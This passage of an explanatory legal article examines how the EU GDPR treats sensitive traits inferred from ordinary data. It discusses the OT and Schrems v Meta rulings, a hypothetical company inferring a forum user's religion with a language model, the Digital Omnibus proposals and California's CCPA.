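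| Purpose limitation | Article 5(1)(b) | A company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. |
| Data minimisation | Article 5(1)(c) | A company may use only the data it needs for its purpose. |
| Storage limitation | Article 5(1)(e) | It may keep the data only for as long as that purpose requires. |
| Erasure | Article 17 | A person can demand deletion, for example if the company no longer needs the data or used them unlawfully. Exceptions protect free expression and research, among other things. |

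Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interest. A company that could use ordinary data without consent will therefore often need explicit consent once the data count as sensitive, so it matters a great deal whether that category includes inferred traits.

### A partner's name on a public website

The first case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The declaration named the person's spouse or partner and listed gifts worth more than €150 and transactions worth more than €3,000. OT, the director of an environmental organisation, did not file one. When the commission found in 2018 that he had broken the law, he went to court, arguing partly that publication would violate his privacy and that of the people he had to name.

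Lithuanian law already barred the commission from publishing sensitive data. A partner's name next to the declarant's may show that a man lives with another man, even though the partner's name is not sensitive in itself. The court in Vilnius asked whether publishing such a name counted as processing sensitive data.

In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data from which sensitive traits can be inferred. The article's wording complicated the question because it refers to data "revealing" religion or political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation. The court accepted that "revealing" includes what a reader can deduce, while "concerning" suggests a more direct link. A literal reading would therefore protect people whose religion could be deduced but not people whose sexual orientation could be,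 and the court rejected that distinction.

The court rejected that reading for two main reasons. The GDPR defines data "concerning" health as data that "reveal" a person's health status, so it does not distinguish between the two words. Article 9 is also meant to give stronger protection where misuse of data could be especially harmful, and it would often fail to do so if it excluded data that reveal a trait indirectly.

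The formal answer mentions only sexual orientation and online publication. Religion should be an easier case, because the article already uses "revealing" for it.

The court also considered that separate entries, when combined, give a detailed picture of someone's private life, and that a website shows this picture to anyone, including people with no interest in corruption. It ruled that Lithuania could not require publication of partners' names or lists of transactions, although publishing gifts and business ties could still be justified. It thought the commission could check the remaining information itself. Wikipedia doesn't have this option because it relies on editors checking each other in public.

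### Advertising from everything Meta had collected

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over its use of his data. Meta collected data about people's activity on Facebook and other websites. It received data about visits to any page with a Facebook Like button, even if the visitor never clicked it. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal website, Schrems visited the sites of political parties and sites for a gay audience, then received advertisements for a politician and advertisements aimed at gay people.

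In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), which concerned Meta, the Court of Justice held that data minimisation forbids a company from using everything it has collected about a person to target advertisements without a time limit or any distinction between kinds of data.

The court set no maximum number of years and left the Austrian court to decide how long Meta could justify keeping the data. But in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, it said that storage for an unlimited period is disproportionate "in any event". A company therefore can't comply just by sorting its data into types if it then keeps all of them indefinitely. noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, points out that Facebook data can date back to 2004.

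In the experiments with Facebook Likes, each further Like improved predictions by less. This suggests that a company with a long log has a weak case for needing its oldest entries, which may make a time limit on data use easier to justify. But the limit may barely reduce what the company can infer about a very active user.

The second question arose from a panel discussion in Vienna in February 2019, where Schrems mentioned he was gay while criticising Facebook's use of data. The event was open to the public, and the European Commission later posted a recording on YouTube. He had never stated his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile.

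The court thought that Schrems might have "manifestly made public" his orientation and left the Austrian court to decide whether he had. Even if he had, Meta could not use other data about his orientation, such as his visits to websites, to personalise advertisements. The exception covers only what he published, and a public statement is not consent to collect more. LexisNexis' *Schrems v Meta (CJEU)* (2025) explains that the court had already decided, in an earlier case against Meta, that merely visiting a website does not make the visit public.

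noyb describes the result as limiting public data to the purposes for which people published them. The formal answer does not go that far. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), its press release, explains that a company may process the published fact itself if it follows the rest of the GDPR. Purpose limitation could still prevent many uses, but the answer about the panel discussion does not define them.

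In late 2025 the Austrian Supreme Court ruled largely in Schrems's favour and ordered Meta to give him full access to his data.

### Religion inferred from ten years of comments

Amina, an invented forum user, has posted 2,500 public comments over ten years. She has never stated her religion, but she has written about fasting and about her brother's wedding at a mosque. A data company in Paris copies all her comments, uses a language model to infer her religion, and records "Muslim, 85% likely" next to her username. It sells the profile to advertisers.

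The company might argue that it doesn't know who she is. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) gives this argument some support. In that case, an EU agency had collected comments from a failed Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed them to a consultancy with codes in place of names. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts from Luxembourg* summarises the ruling as meaning that data can be personal for the organisation that coded them and anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify anyone.

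That is unlikely to help the company in Paris. Amina's username is a public identifier, and anyone can find her account by searching for a sentence from one of her comments. Language models have also made it cheaper to connect an account to a name, so the company would have trouble showing that identification was not reasonably likely.

Some of the other points are fairly settled. The label is sensitive data because it records a religion, and in the earlier case against Meta the court held that the protection for sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct. Under *Schrems*, the company also can't keep ten years of comments indefinitely for advertising. The court's answer in that case covers any "controller", meaning anyone who decides why and how to use the data. It mentions social networks only as an example, so it applies even though the company isn't one.

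It is less clear whether Amina has made her religion public. Schrems had not published his visits to websites, whereas all of Amina's comments are public. The company could argue that it used only what she chose to show everyone. She could answer that she published remarks about fasting and a wedding, not a statement of her faith. Her argument seems stronger, since the court reads the exception narrowly and requires a deliberate act, but neither ruling decides the point.

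If she had once written "as a Muslim", the company could probably rely on the exception for that comment. It would still need a legal basis for using the comment, and the exception would not automatically extend to the other 2,499.

Amina could demand that the company delete the label and its copy of the comments, but first she would have to learn that they exist. The GDPR generally requires a company that obtains data from elsewhere to tell the person within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A company with millions of usernames and no email addresses would probably rely on that exception. Even if the company deleted its data, copies held by others would remain.

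The result also depends on who reads the comments. The GDPR does not apply to a neighbour who reads them out of curiosity and keeps the conclusion to himself. A university studying religious debate could rely on the regulation's exceptions for research.

### How strong does a clue have to be?

The case for protecting inferred traits is that people can suffer the same harm whether or not they stated the trait. An employer who infers Amina's religion can reject her for it even if she never disclosed it. If the law protected only direct statements, companies could avoid it by predicting the trait instead of asking. Few of the users labelled gay in the 2013 study of Facebook Likes had Liked an explicitly gay page, so a rule limited to obvious evidence would not have protected most of them. People need the same protection when a prediction is wrong, because it can be just as dangerous to them.

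The main objection is that almost any data would then count as sensitive. Even a Like for Britney Spears might qualify. A surname may suggest ethnic origin, and a grocery order may suggest religion or illness. If a shop needed explicit consent to store every such record, it would have to ask so often that customers would soon agree without reading.

In *OT*, the deduction took one step and was nearly certain. The court referred to data "liable" to reveal a trait but did not say how likely a correct deduction had to be. It went somewhat further in October 2024 in *Lindenapotheke*, a German case about an online pharmacy, where it held that orders for medicines are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the person who ordered them. A probable inference can therefore be enough, but an order for heart medicine is much stronger evidence than a Like for a singer.

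Wikipedia edit counts would be a hard case. Rizoiu and colleagues' model would probably be wrong about most of the editors it flagged as Muslim, but if a company published their names as a list of Muslims, the list would still clearly be sensitive. Treating every editor's count of help-page edits as religious data would be much stranger.

One solution would be to treat ordinary records as sensitive only when someone uses them to infer a trait. That would distinguish the company in Paris from the forum that only stores Amina's comments. But this approach is hard to reconcile with *OT*, because the Lithuanian commission was not trying to learn anyone's orientation.

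A threshold based on probability would have a different problem, because a comment could become sensitive after it was posted. Taken together, ten of Amina's comments might fall below the threshold and 2,500 above it, so her later comments could make the earlier ones sensitive. A better language model could also push an old log over the threshold, even if she wrote nothing more.

Whether weak clues count as sensitive data matters more since *Russmedia*, a December 2025 ruling about a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication, and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. The ruling concerned a marketplace, so it does not establish a similar duty for forums. If such a duty did apply to forums, and every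 weak clue counted as sensitive, moderators would have to screen nearly everything.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. A leaked earlier draft would have limited the special categories to data that reveal a trait directly. This change would have reversed the central point of *OT*, but the Commission left it out of the published proposal.

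The proposal included a narrower definition of personal data. Information would not necessarily be personal for a company that could not identify the person it relates to, even if another organisation could. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

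The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and kept the current definition of personal data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had welcomed the same choice in an earlier Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) instead criticises the Council for dropping a plan to give a body other than the data protection authorities a say in interpreting the definition. It argues that those authorities resist any meaningful limit on what counts as personal data.

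The Council of the EU wants to make AI training easier. Companies could train models on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, while people would have a right to object, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org. White reports that the Council would also allow sensitive data in training, with safeguards. Latvia had objected in comments to the Council that a special exception for one technology could fragment the law.

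According to Truth on the Market, the Commission's version of this exception covers sensitive data that appear incidentally in training. This would not let the company in Paris label Amina's religion, because the company sets out to find sensitive data. But it could let an AI company train on her comments without first removing every remark about fasting. That training could still affect her privacy, because Iyyer found that models are better at recognising people whose writing was in their training data.

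None of this is law yet. According to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl reports that Parliament should agree on its position in February 2027 and can then begin negotiating with the Council. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text.

### A different rule in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to build a profile of someone. However, it excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. Amina's comments would therefore mostly fall outside the California law, while the GDPR covers them even though they are public.

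The label "Muslim" is a harder case, because Amina never published it. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that people could ask to see inferences a business had drawn from public information. But the exclusion then covered only government records, so the opinion does not clearly settle whether people could also ask to see inferences drawn from forum comments.
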